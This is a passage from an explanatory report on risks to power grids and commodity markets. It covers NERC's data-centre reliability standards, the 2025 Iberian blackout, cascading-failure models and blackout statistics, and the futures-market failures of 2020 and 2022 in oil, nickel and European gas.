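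The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), followed a survey of grid companies. NERC had found that they generally lacked sufficient processes or methods for dealing with the risks from data centres. Many were waiting for another organisation to act, usually their regional grid operator, according to ESIG's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026). The alert asked grid companies to take seven "essential actions":

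1. Collect the data needed to simulate each site, including its backup settings, how fast its demand can change and what computing it does.
2. Study what would happen if many sites left the grid together.
3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use.
4. Test new sites before they enter normal service, if possible with the computers running and the voltage 10% too high and too low.
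5. Find and fix problems that would make sites disconnect during ordinary faults.
6. Install recorders that capture how sites behave during disturbances.
7. Set up direct contact with site operators and send them instructions in an emergency.

The reason for the third action is that a building's risk to the grid can change with the software it runs. A site that switches from storing data to training AI may look the same from outside but put a very different load on the grid.

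None of the seven actions is mandatory, and grid companies face no penalty for not taking them. The companies only had to acknowledge the alert and answer 33 questions by 3 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Data centres had even fewer obligations, because NERC's standards bind only companies on its register. NERC was therefore drafting rules to register data centres of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts (kV) or above.

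### What has changed since August

No summary of the August answers appears to be public, but rulemaking has moved faster. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), to submit its first standards for data centres by the end of the year. FERC must approve NERC's standards before they take effect.

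In August, NERC raised the proposed registration threshold to 50 MW at 100 kV. Brinckman reports that this would still cover about 86% of the data-centre load expected by the end of 2027. The remaining load, about 11 GW, is roughly three times what Virginia lost in July, although it is spread over many smaller sites.

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the draft standards, which would make parts of the alert mandatory. Data centres would have to supply data for simulations, record disturbances and follow grid operators' instructions. They would have to update their data at least every 13 months, and sooner after certain changes, but each regional planner would decide which changes require an earlier update. A data centre can switch from answering chatbot users to training a model within a day, so a planner who doesn't require an update after such a switch could be working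 from badly outdated data.

The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, Patel reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

NERC's first standards do not include a minimum requirement for "ride-through", meaning that a site stays connected during a brief disturbance or returns promptly afterwards. This requirement would most directly prevent a repeat of the July event, and NERC expects to add one in 2027.

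Regional rules are further ahead. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) proposes that a data centre could reduce its demand during a deep voltage dip but would have to restore more than 90% of it within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A site that disconnected after counting three dips and stayed off the grid for hours would break the proposed rule if the dips were within the depth and length it covers.

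Texas has had a similar rule in force since 1 August 2026, but it exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and some that had already signed connection agreements. Exemptions like these leave much of the existing risk in place, but they are hard to avoid altogether because some older equipment can't ride through a dip. Savalia says some fixes require only new settings, while others are design changes that take years.

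### Could agents move a dangerous amount of computing?

An AI agent that rents computing power could look for the cheapest site, avoid one that has failed or postpone work until power is cheaper. If many agents made the same choice at once, they could shift electricity demand much as smart chargers do. This is conjecture, and there seems to be no documented case of AI agents disturbing a grid this way.

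Ordinary software already does some of this. In 2021, Google announced that it was moving flexible work between data centres according to where clean electricity was available. Bitcoin miners in Texas shut down when electricity is expensive, and one of them, Riot Platforms, earned about $32 million in credits by doing so in August 2023. Miners that all stop at the same price would behave like the simulated Belgian batteries, which switched fully on or off at set prices.

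The size of a shift in electricity demand between data centres depends on how much spare equipment the destination has. Suppose a group of data centres draws 1 GW when busy and 0.4 GW when idle. Moving all its work elsewhere would cut local demand by 0.6 GW. Demand at the destination could rise by the same amount only if it had as many idle processors as the first group had been using, and owners of expensive AI chips try not to leave them idle.

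Where the work moves also matters. As with the fictional cloud outage, moving work within one grid hardly changes total demand, although it does change power flows and local voltages. Texas has its own grid, so moving work there from Virginia would leave the grid serving Virginia with a surplus and the Texas grid with a shortage. Chatbot requests can be redirected within seconds, whereas a large training job usually has to save its progress and copy it to the new site first. A sudden shift is therefore more likely to come from AI models answering users than from training.

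Electricity prices probably pose a smaller risk than a shared fault or outage. An owner whose chips cost far more than the power they use has little reason to stop them for a modest price rise. But a faulty scheduling program could pause or restart every job it manages, regardless of cost.

### Trials in which computing helped

Changing demand quickly can also help a grid that is short of power. In a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-processor cluster by 25% for three hours during high demand. It slowed or paused flexible jobs and kept the others within agreed performance limits. The trial showed that the method works on real equipment in a commercial data centre. But the cluster drew a tiny fraction of what Virginia lost in July, so the trial did not show how thousands of sites would behave together.

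Google has also postponed non-urgent work, such as processing YouTube videos, when grids were under strain. In both cases someone decided how much demand to cut and when to restore it. Agents that each pursue the lowest price would not be coordinated in this way unless a grid operator or cloud company did it.

Limits on how quickly each site may change its demand would help, and PJM plans to develop them in early 2027. But like the limit proposed for Dutch batteries, they would not cap the combined change from all sites together. Meier reports that a NERC working group plans to propose requiring grid companies to study the loss and return of whole clusters of data centres. These studies would at least show how large a combined change each region's grid could withstand.

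## Once a disturbance enters the grid, what stops it from spreading?

Several layers of automatic equipment normally stop a disturbance within seconds or minutes. They work best against short circuits and sudden gaps between supply and demand, and less well against a fast rise in voltage, which blacked out Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The three losses of generation that led to the final collapse totalled 2,010 MW, about half the load that Virginia's data centres dropped in July 2026.

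### The defences in order

If the disturbance starts with a short circuit, protective relays first disconnect the damaged line, and the power takes other routes. Operators prepare for this by running the grid so that it can lose any single large component without overloading the rest.

If the grid loses generation, its frequency falls and reserves respond automatically. Mainland Europe keeps about 3,000 MW of these fast reserves, enough to cover the loss of two large nuclear reactors, and they reach full output within 30 seconds. Slower reserves take over during the next 15 minutes, which frees the fast ones for the next fault.

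Automatic load shedding begins if the frequency keeps falling. Relays in local substations measure the frequency and cut off customers in steps, without instructions from a control room. Under EU rules, the first step comes at 49 Hz, and by 48 Hz the relays should have disconnected roughly 45% of demand. If the frequency falls to about 47.5 Hz, power stations start to disconnect to protect their machines, and a total blackout is then hard to avoid.

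The last defence is to split the grid into islands. When generators in one region fall out of step with those in another, relays open the lines between them. An island survives if it can balance its own supply and demand. In July 2021, a wildfire in southern France disabled power lines and cut Spain and Portugal off from the rest of the continent. Load shedding stopped the fall in frequency, and operators reconnected the peninsula in about half an hour.

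Load shedding, which prevented a total blackout in Huang and colleagues' simulations of hacked air conditioners, solves only one problem, a shortage of power.

### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes reactive power as energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment. Coils store energy in magnetic fields and return it twice in every cycle of the current. Capacitors do the same with electric fields, but they store energy while coils return it. This energy does no useful work. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (Mvar).

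Lightly loaded high-voltage lines can push the voltage around them too high. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, which changes a lot. Suppose a busy line produces and absorbs 100 Mvar. If its current halves, it still produces about 100 Mvar but absorbs only 25 Mvar, and the surplus of 75 Mvar raises the voltage nearby.

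Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances, because sending a lot of it requires a large difference in voltage between the two ends. So each region needs its own equipment to control voltage. Conventional power stations provide most of this control by automatically adjusting how much reactive power they produce or absorb. Operators can also connect large coils called shunt reactors, which operators in Spain switched by hand.

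Solar and wind farms can control voltage too, and they do in Portugal and Britain. In Spain, they ran at a fixed power factor, which means that their reactive power stayed in a constant ratio to their output whatever the voltage was:

reactive power = output × tan(arccos(power factor))

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar of reactive power for every megawatt it produces. If it cuts its output, it absorbs less reactive power, and the voltage rises even if it was already too high.

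### Half an hour of side effects

The blackout came after grid operators had successfully dealt with a different problem. At 12:03, power flows and voltages in Iberia began to swing 0.63 times a second because of the electronic controls of a solar or wind plant. A slower swing began at 12:19, with generators in Iberia speeding up as those in eastern Europe slowed down, and vice versa.

Operators damped the swings by reconnecting power lines and reducing exports to France. Both steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Operators also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage dipped during the swings. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and voltages were within their limits. Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected then, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the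 official investigation.

The south-west, where most of the solar and wind farms were, had few conventional plants to control the voltage. The Spanish government's committee of inquiry, the Comité de análisis 28A, found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten thermal units across the country for this job. Only two were in the south-west, and one of those broke down the evening before.

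### Ninety seconds

The panel's timetable of the collapse, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and Bialek summarise it, runs as follows:

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large solar and wind plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller solar and wind plants reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Net demand on local networks rises, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect | about 317 MW |
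| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and takes solar, wind and solar-thermal plants with it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar and solar-thermal plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Solar and wind plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
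| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the peninsula is dark | |

More than 50 million people lost power. The changes up to 12:33:18 add up to 3,035 MW, close to all of mainland Europe's fast reserve. That would have been a serious shortage, but it had built up over more than a minute, and the rest of the continent could help cover it. However, help from abroad could not lower the voltage in Andalusia.

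The size of a loss in megawatts is a poor guide to how much it raises the voltage, as two losses early in the sequence show. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the first 500 MW reduction removed about 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption. The Granada trip involved only 355 MW but removed 165 Mvar, so it did more to raise the voltage.

Their method for predicting the next trip can be simplified to one ratio:

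share of margin used = S × Q / h

Q is the absorption just lost, S is how much each lost megavar raises the voltage at another plant, and h is that plant's margin, meaning how far its voltage is below the level at which its relay trips. In an invented example, S is 0.02 kV per Mvar and h is 5 kV. Losing 165 Mvar raises the voltage by 3.3 kV, which is 66% of the margin, so the plant stays connected with 1.7 kV left. Losing another 100 Mvar raises the voltage by 2 kV and disconnects the plant. The grid then loses that plant's absorption too, which reduces the margin at neighbouring plants.

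Spain let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left little margin before generators could disconnect. Many relays also measured the voltage behind a transformer, inside the plant or its local network, where it could be too high while the voltage on the main grid was normal. Just before the Granada trip, the main grid there was at 417.9 kV, below the 435 kV limit.

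Each plant tripped to protect its own equipment, and together these trips brought down the system. This is close to an emergent failure, except that some of the parts were faulty. The panel found relays set to trip below the required voltage, some without any delay. It could not establish why most of the last 928 MW disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some plant owners had no fault records to hand over.

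### Why load shedding could not help

Load shedding started on time and worked as designed, but it was the wrong remedy for high voltage. Cutting off customers removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose further. The investigation found that blocking load shedding would not have saved the grid, because the cascade had already gone too far. More spinning machines, which add inertia, would not have been enough either. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values".

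Operators had no time to intervene by hand. The voltage in Spain exceeded 440 kV for only 16 seconds before the grid collapsed, too short to count as a voltage violation on the European scale for classifying incidents. The scale's threshold is 30 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

Power electronics built for voltage control respond within about a tenth of a second and could have slowed the rise in voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) calculates how much fast reserve a grid needs, by location and response time. Albustami and Taha's method flagged every event that led to further trips in their tests, including one on a 2,000-node model that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. Both sets of tests used simulated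 grids. A control room would also need to know the relay settings of hundreds of plants, which the Iberian investigators struggled to obtain even after the blackout.

### How much did prices contribute?

Prices may have contributed to the disturbance, but the panel did not conclude that the market caused the blackout. Day-ahead prices for the middle of the day on 28 April were zero or negative. When prices are negative, a solar farm has to pay to deliver its electricity, so it can save money by switching off, which its electronics can do within seconds. According to Balkan Green Energy News, the government's inquiry judged that negative prices probably caused a fall in solar output between 10:30 and 11:10, when voltage also rose. The grid survived that episode and collapsed more than an hour later.

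According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel said in general terms that rapid changes by power plants, storage or consumers can abruptly alter power flows and put the grid under stress, particularly when the power factor is fixed. The article gives a rapid cut in solar output after negative prices as an example when explaining a recommendation. The simplified diagram of causes in ENTSO-E's briefing includes renewable plants that do not react to voltage, but not prices.

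These accounts don't specify how much of the 500 MW reduction at 12:32 was due to prices. Power Magazine lists schedule changes, market signals and protective trips as reasons the output of such plants can drop, but doesn't break down the total by cause. Early slides by EPRI (2025) noted a frequency step of about 0.05 Hz at 12:30, which might have come from a change of trading period, deliberate cuts in output or a plant tripping.

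As a rough upper limit, prices could account for 708 MW of the 3,035 MW, or less than a quarter, if they explained all of the 500 MW and the 208 MW at smaller plants. A grid with good voltage control should be able to cope with solar and wind plants reducing their output by that much over a minute.

The concern about fast schedule changes is stronger for the months after the blackout. In late September 2025, Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, warned Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, of new abrupt voltage swings. The CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) quotes the operator's explanation that plants connected through electronics were changing output almost in a single step, and that these changes had grown after Spain introduced quarter-hour trading in its intraday market in March 2025. In Germany, however, quarter-hour contracts had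 reduced the large imbalances on the hour. Both effects are plausible, since shorter contracts follow demand more closely but give fast plants four times as many occasions to change output abruptly.

Spain has since made many plants change output gradually when their schedules change. Companies objected to the cost of the emergency measures and asked for a fuller study of the causes. Other possible causes included large industrial consumers, abrupt changes in cross-border trade and Red Eléctrica's own switching of lines and reactors. Responsibility for the blackout itself is also in dispute. The CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several power companies in April 2026, while Red Eléctrica maintains that it did not fail.

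The location and speed of a change that software agents make to the grid can matter as much as its size. A trading program that switches 500 MW of solar plants in one region could be harmless when conventional plants nearby are controlling the voltage, but dangerous when they are not. The price would be the same in both cases, so the program could not detect the danger from it.

### What held, and how the power came back

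Separation protected the rest of the continent. Once the lines to France had disconnected, the collapsing grid could not draw more power through them, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance elsewhere apart from a brief one in south-west France. The separation did not protect Spain or Portugal. Portugal's solar and wind plants were helping to control its voltage, and none of its generators had tripped before 12:33:18, but its grid was still connected to Spain's.

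Restarting a grid after a blackout is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators used stations that can start without outside power, mostly hydroelectric ones, and built islands, or small separate grids, around them, while France and Morocco supplied power across their borders. Several islands collapsed or failed to start, partly because solar plants that nobody could control reconnected at the wrong time. Telephone systems at local network companies and power stations also failed.

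Portugal's grid was fully back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16, though many areas regained power much sooner. Nothing important had burned out, so engineers could restart the existing equipment instead of replacing it. The blackout met the first three conditions for a catastrophe but mostly did not meet the fourth, at least by the standards of global risk.

The event may not be unique. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had blamed overvoltage for a blackout in North Macedonia. Electronic converters run by ordinary control software, without AI, are replacing spinning machines. Bialek expects this to bring more surprises, because engineers understand single converters well but don't yet understand how thousands of them behave together.

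### Can linked networks collapse all at once?

Power grids and communication networks depend on each other. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues studied how this mutual dependence affects the risk of collapse. They started from the 2003 Italian blackout, in which power stations and the communication network that controlled them reportedly disabled each other.

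Their model has two networks of equal size. Each node in one network depends on a partner in the other, and it works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes at random disables their partners, which breaks up the second network and disables more nodes in the first. For randomly wired networks, the outcome follows from one equation:

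P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

Here p is the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, P is the share still working at the end, and k is the average number of links per node. For a single network, the equation is the same without the square. With an average of four links per node, the working share of a single network shrinks gradually as the initial damage increases, and reaches zero when the damage reaches 75%. In the linked pair, damage of 38% leaves about 37% of nodes working but damage of 39% leaves none, so an operator would get little warning before the collapse.

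However, the model does not simulate the flow of electricity. In the model, failure reaches a node only through its links and its partner, whereas real current spreads over every available path at once, so losing one line can overload another far away. Paul Hines and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010). They simulated failures and attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and on a standard test grid, then compared measures based only on the pattern of connections with the size of the blackout in a model of power flows. For individual failures, the two agreed only weakly. They studied single grids, but their objection applies at least as strongly to a linked pair of networks.

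A communication network can also help a grid, for example by letting a control centre reduce demand before lines overload. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), by Mert Korkali, Hines and colleagues, included this benefit in its models. In the more realistic models, closer links between power and communications made the system less vulnerable, except in the most extreme case, where failures passed freely between the two. The practical advice is to let the two systems share information but limit the ways a failure in one can disable the other, for instance with backup batteries at communication sites.

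The Iberian blackout supports the critics' account of how cascades spread. The collapse spread through changes in voltage, which Buldyrev's model leaves out, and the known communication failures came afterwards and slowed the restart. But the collapse was as abrupt as the model would predict. Voltages were within their limits at 12:32, and the peninsula was dark before 12:34. A feedback that becomes stronger than the controls opposing it can cause a sudden collapse even without two interdependent networks.

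### Why very large blackouts are less rare than they seem

The distribution of blackout sizes has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a very large blackout falls only slowly as size increases. By contrast, quantities such as people's heights cluster around an average, and extreme values hardly ever occur.

Aaron Clauset and colleagues analysed 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002 in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009). Among the larger ones, the chance of a blackout affecting more than a given number of customers fell by a factor of about 2.5 each time that number doubled (a power law with an exponent of about −1.3). A blackout affecting over 10 million customers would then be about 20 times rarer than one affecting over 1 million. If the chance instead fell exponentially, by a factor of about 2.5 for each extra million customers, the larger blackout would be more than 3,000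 times rarer.

The total harm is also concentrated in a few events. If this pattern continued up to 100 million customers and then stopped, about one in 20 of the blackouts affecting over 1 million customers would affect over 10 million, but these would account for about a third of all the customers affected. An average over a decade without large blackouts would leave out most of the risk.

Cascades could naturally explain why blackout sizes have a heavy tail. Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average. If λ is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is 1 / (1 − λ). That is 2 if λ is 0.5, 10 if λ is 0.9 and 100 if λ is 0.99. When λ is close to 1, most chains die out quickly, but a few become enormous, which produces the heavy tail. Benjamin Carreras and colleagues argued in 2004 that grids drift towards this point. Growing demand and pressure to save money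 use up spare capacity until a large blackout prompts investment, and then the cycle begins again. The pattern of US blackouts fits this idea, but a mixture of small faults and large storms could also produce a heavy tail without this drift.

The exact shape of the tail is uncertain because only 59 of the 211 blackouts were large enough to count towards the estimate, and Clauset and colleagues could not rule out other distributions. Within their margin of error, the factor of 20 could be from 10 to 40. A blackout also cannot affect more customers than the grid has, and separation can impose a much lower limit, as it did at the French border. We cannot infer from the slope what would happen if software disturbed several separate grids on the same day, because the American records contain no such event.

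## Can a failure in commodity futures markets interrupt physical supply?

Failures in commodity futures markets have cost companies billions of dollars but have rarely interrupted physical supply. US crude oil fell to −$37.63 a barrel in April 2020, London's nickel market closed for eight days in March 2022, and several European governments had to help energy companies meet demands for cash later that year. None of these events seems to have caused a shortage by itself, and investigators did not blame AI agents for any of them. Oil, metal and grain can stay in storage for months, so a sudden price change affects their supply much less than it affects a power grid, where batteries respond to prices within seconds.

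### Futures, margin and delivery

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of a commodity on a later date at a price agreed now. A farmer can sell wheat futures in spring to fix the price of the autumn harvest. The buyer is "long" and gains if the price rises, while the seller is "short" and gains if it falls.

Most traders never handle the goods, because they cancel their position with an opposite trade before the contract expires. Only about 1% of the US crude oil futures traded end in delivery, according to *Low liquidity and limited available storage pushed WTI crude oil futures prices* (2020) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Even so, the possibility of delivery normally pulls the futures price towards the physical price as the contract expires.

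A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. To protect itself, it collects a deposit called initial margin. It also collects each day's losses in cash, called variation margin, and passes the money to the traders who gained.

Suppose a gas supplier expects to deliver 10 million MWh next winter at whatever the market price is then. To protect itself against a fall, it sells futures for the same amount at €100 per MWh. The price then rises to €200, and the futures lose:

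10,000,000 MWh × €100 per MWh = €1 billion

The supplier is no poorer, because its gas is now worth €1 billion more, but it has to pay the clearing house almost at once, months before its customers pay for the gas. If the clearing house also raises the initial margin from €20 to €40 per MWh because prices have become more volatile, the supplier needs another €200 million.

If the supplier can't pay, its bank or the clearing house closes the position by buying futures. That pushes the price up further and increases the margin calls on everyone else who is short, a spiral known as a short squeeze.

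### How a futures price reaches physical supply

Companies use futures prices to decide what to produce and store. When oil for delivery in six months costs much more than oil today, traders fill storage tanks. When every future price is low, producers drill fewer wells.

Many supply contracts also set their prices automatically from futures prices. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC)'s *Interim Staff Report* (2020) describes how oil contracts often use an average of futures prices over a calendar month. Suppose a contract takes a simple average of 21 trading days, and the price on one of them is −$37.63 instead of $18.27. The average then falls by $55.90 / 21, or about $2.66 a barrel. The buyer pays the seller less but receives the same amount of oil.

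Contracts can keep following a benchmark that no longer reflects real trade. The energy trader Mercuria has accused the Baltic Exchange, which publishes shipping benchmarks, of continuing to publish one after disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had made it meaningless, according to Law360's *Mercuria Says Baltic Kept Flawed Rate Amid Hormuz Crisis*. This is only Mercuria's allegation, but it shows how a physical disruption can make a price unreliable while other companies still depend on it.

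Margin calls affect supply by using up cash that a company needs for fuel, freight and wages. Even bankruptcy doesn't necessarily stop deliveries, since an administrator or a government can keep a gas company running. The danger is greatest if many suppliers run out of cash at the same time and nobody will lend to them.

### How long a wrong price has to last

A price that is wrong for a few minutes rarely changes what companies plant, pump or ship, because changing course costs money. For an oil well, the break-even time is roughly:

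days = cost of stopping and restarting / (barrels per day × loss per barrel)

Suppose an oil well produces 100 barrels a day at a running cost of $30 a barrel, and stopping and restarting it would cost $50,000. At an oil price of $20 a barrel, the well loses $1,000 a day, so stopping makes sense only if the owner expects the low price to last more than 50 days. At −$37.63 a barrel, it loses $6,763 a day, and the price would still have to last more than a week for stopping to save money.

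Companies make these decisions slowly, so short-lived price errors pass before they affect physical supply. This protection would weaken if companies let software agents cancel shipments or change production in response to live prices, although storage and the cost of changing plans would still provide some protection.

### Oil below zero

On 20 April 2020, the price of the May futures contract for West Texas Intermediate (WTI) crude, the main US benchmark, fell below zero. The contract was due to expire the next day. Each WTI contract covers 1,000 barrels, delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma.

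The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and storage was filling up. According to EIA, the tanks at Cushing were 76% full, and companies had already reserved some of the remaining space. *The Negative Pricing of the May 2020 WTI Contract* (Fernandez-Perez, Fuertes and Miffre, 2022) cites an estimate that the contracts still open before trading on 20 April covered about six times as much oil as the remaining space could hold. The usual ratio at that stage was about 1.5. Traders who were long and had nowhere to store the oil had to sell their contracts at whatever price they could get.

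The May WTI contract opened at $17.73 on 20 April, fell below zero at 14:08 New York time and settled at −$37.63 less than half an hour later. Its price was positive again by about 20:00 but dipped below zero overnight, and the contract expired the next day at $10.01. Contracts for later months stayed positive throughout. The May contract made up only 4.5% of open WTI contracts when trading began on the 20th.

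Futures prices did affect physical oil in the weeks before the crash. From early March, oil for later delivery was so much more expensive than oil for May that traders could profit by buying May oil, selling it for a later month and storing it in between. Fernandez-Perez and colleagues found that stocks at Cushing responded to this price gap 4.3 times as strongly as usual in March and April. The gap lasted weeks, long enough for companies to rent tanks and fill them. Storing oil was a sensible response to a surplus, but it used up the space that other traders needed on 20 April.

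US oil production then fell by 1.99 million barrels a day in May, or 16.6%, the largest monthly drop since at least 1980. In North Dakota, companies shut 6,770 wells, according to S&P Global (2020). EIA's *U.S. crude oil production in May has a record monthly decrease* (2020) attributes the national fall to the pandemic's effect on demand. The price averaged only $17 over the whole of April, so the cuts should not be blamed on one afternoon of negative prices. Refineries needed less oil, so the cuts did not create a shortage.

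The role of algorithms is unclear because CFTC staff did not identify a root cause. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, called the staff's work "incomplete and inadequate" for that reason. Fernandez-Perez and colleagues blame the price fall mainly on a lack of storage and willing buyers. They say margin calls probably made the fall worse, as did orders that let traders agree in advance to buy at the day's final price. A trader could place such orders and then sell heavily to push the final price down.

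A lawsuit accuses the London firm Vega Capital and 12 of its traders of doing something like this. According to The National (2022), the suit claims that for several of the traders, between 96.2% and 99.7% of transactions moved in the same direction at the same time. *Class Certified In Suit Over Oil Market's Historic Price Crash* (Perera, 2025) reports that a judge allowed the case to proceed as a class action in June 2025. That decision did not settle whether the claims are true. If they are, this was herding by people who did not need shared software to act together.

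Ordinary software did fail that day at Interactive Brokers, a broker that had not prepared its system for negative prices. Its customers could not see those prices or place orders at them, so they could not get out as the market fell. CFTC (2021) reports that the affected customers lost more than $82.57 million by the firm's initial count. The failure had no known effect on oil supply.

### Nickel in March 2022

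The London Metal Exchange (LME) sets the price that much of the world's metal industry uses. Its main nickel contract more than trebled between 4 and 8 March 2022, after Russia, a large nickel producer, had invaded Ukraine. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reconstructed the events in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025):

| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 March, 1:00 | just under $30,000 | Trading opens |
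| Monday, 18:59 | $50,300 | Trading closes |
| Tuesday 8 March, 4:49 | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands |
| Tuesday, 6:08 | $101,365 | The price has risen 44% in 24 minutes |
| Tuesday, 6:33 | $80,010 | The price has fallen back |
| Tuesday, 8:15 | | The LME suspends nickel trading |

Price bands are automatic controls that reject trades at prices too far from recent ones. The LME's staff thought of them mainly as protection against typing errors and rogue algorithms. When the bands blocked trades that people had intended, the night shift widened them and finally turned them off. The shift had no instructions to tell senior managers, who learned of this about a day later.

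Algorithms therefore mattered mostly because staff saw them as a danger. The FCA found that the largest driver of the price swings was the interaction between the exchange and very large positions held outside it in private contracts, which the LME could not see. The best-known holder was Tsingshan, a Chinese producer of nickel and stainless steel that was heavily short. Most of its own metal was of types that the LME did not accept, so it could not simply deliver that metal to close its position.

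Margin calls on Monday morning reached a record $5.1 billion. At Tuesday's price of about $80,000, they would have been around $20 billion and could have bankrupted several LME members. The exchange cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight and kept the market closed until 16 March. Tsingshan's banks agreed not to demand more margin while the company reduced its position.

The closure left nickel buyers without their usual reference price for eight days. Common stainless steel contains about 8% nickel, so a rise in the nickel price from $30,000 to $80,000 a tonne would add $4,000 to the cost of a tonne of steel. A mill has good reason to postpone orders when it can't tell which price will apply. But mines and smelters could still operate, and the FCA described a significant risk to the wider economy, not a shortage.

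### European energy companies run short of cash

Europe's margin calls in 2022 came closest to threatening essential supplies. *Financial stability risks from energy derivatives markets* (Furtuna, Grassi and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Central Bank, reports that the benchmark gas price reached €227 per MWh on 7 March and €339 in late August, 18 times its level at the start of 2021. The €112 increase between those peaks slightly exceeded the rise in the worked example. By mid-2022, companies also had to post about twice as much initial margin as in late 2021.

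Companies borrowed to meet margin calls. Bank credit lines to power producers in the euro area rose from about €3 billion to more than €6 billion between March and April, and Germany guaranteed credit for companies facing the calls. In September, Sweden offered guarantees worth up to 250 billion kronor and Finland prepared a €10 billion scheme. Finland also arranged a €2.35 billion loan for the utility Fortum.

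A manager at the Norwegian energy company Equinor estimated that at least $1.5 trillion in cash was tied up in margin, according to Fuller Treacy Money's *Energy Trading Stressed by Margin Calls of $1.5 Trillion*. The manager said the physical market was still working and the problem was confined to derivatives, the contracts that companies use to fix prices.

Credit can get a company through a temporary lack of cash, but some of the companies that needed rescuing had made losses that credit couldn't recover. Germany nationalised the gas importer Uniper mainly because Russia had stopped delivering gas and Uniper had to buy expensive replacements for its customers.

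Furtuna and colleagues name disruption to Russian gas exports as the main trigger of the price surge, and do not blame algorithms. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, found that commodity markets largely absorbed the shock, with nickel the one major exception. Its report *The Financial Stability Aspects of Commodities Markets* (2023) also warns that some European companies may have hedged less to avoid margin calls. Hedging less saves cash but leaves a company more exposed to price changes.

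The outcome depended on governments and banks that could still lend. Four banks handled about 85% of the exchange-traded energy positions that Furtuna and colleagues examined, so a software outage at two of them during a price spike could have been far more serious than the spike alone.

### Do financial traders drive commodity prices?

If financial trading can push prices away from supply and demand for months, it could affect physical supply far more than a crash that lasts minutes. In May 2008, the fund manager Michael Masters argued to the US Senate that this had happened, because money in commodity index funds had grown from $13 billion in 2003 to $260 billion in early 2008 and had driven up the prices of food and oil. An index fund holds a fixed basket of commodity futures, whatever the harvest or the state of the oil market.

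*Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities* (Ke Tang and Wei Xiong, 2012) provides some evidence that financial investors influence commodity prices. From about 2004, US futures prices of other commodities moved increasingly in step with oil, more so for commodities in the two main indices than for those outside them. Prices in China showed no similar change. This suggests that investors linked markets that had been largely separate, but it does not show that they raised the average price.

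Brian Henderson, Neil Pearson and Li Wang isolated cause and effect better in *New Evidence on the Financialization of Commodity Markets* (2015). They studied bank-issued notes whose payout depends on a commodity's price. A bank that sells such a note to investors buys futures to protect itself, and the timing has little to do with news about the commodity. Prices rose on the days when banks bought, typically by a few tenths of a per cent, which is tiny compared with the surge of 2008.

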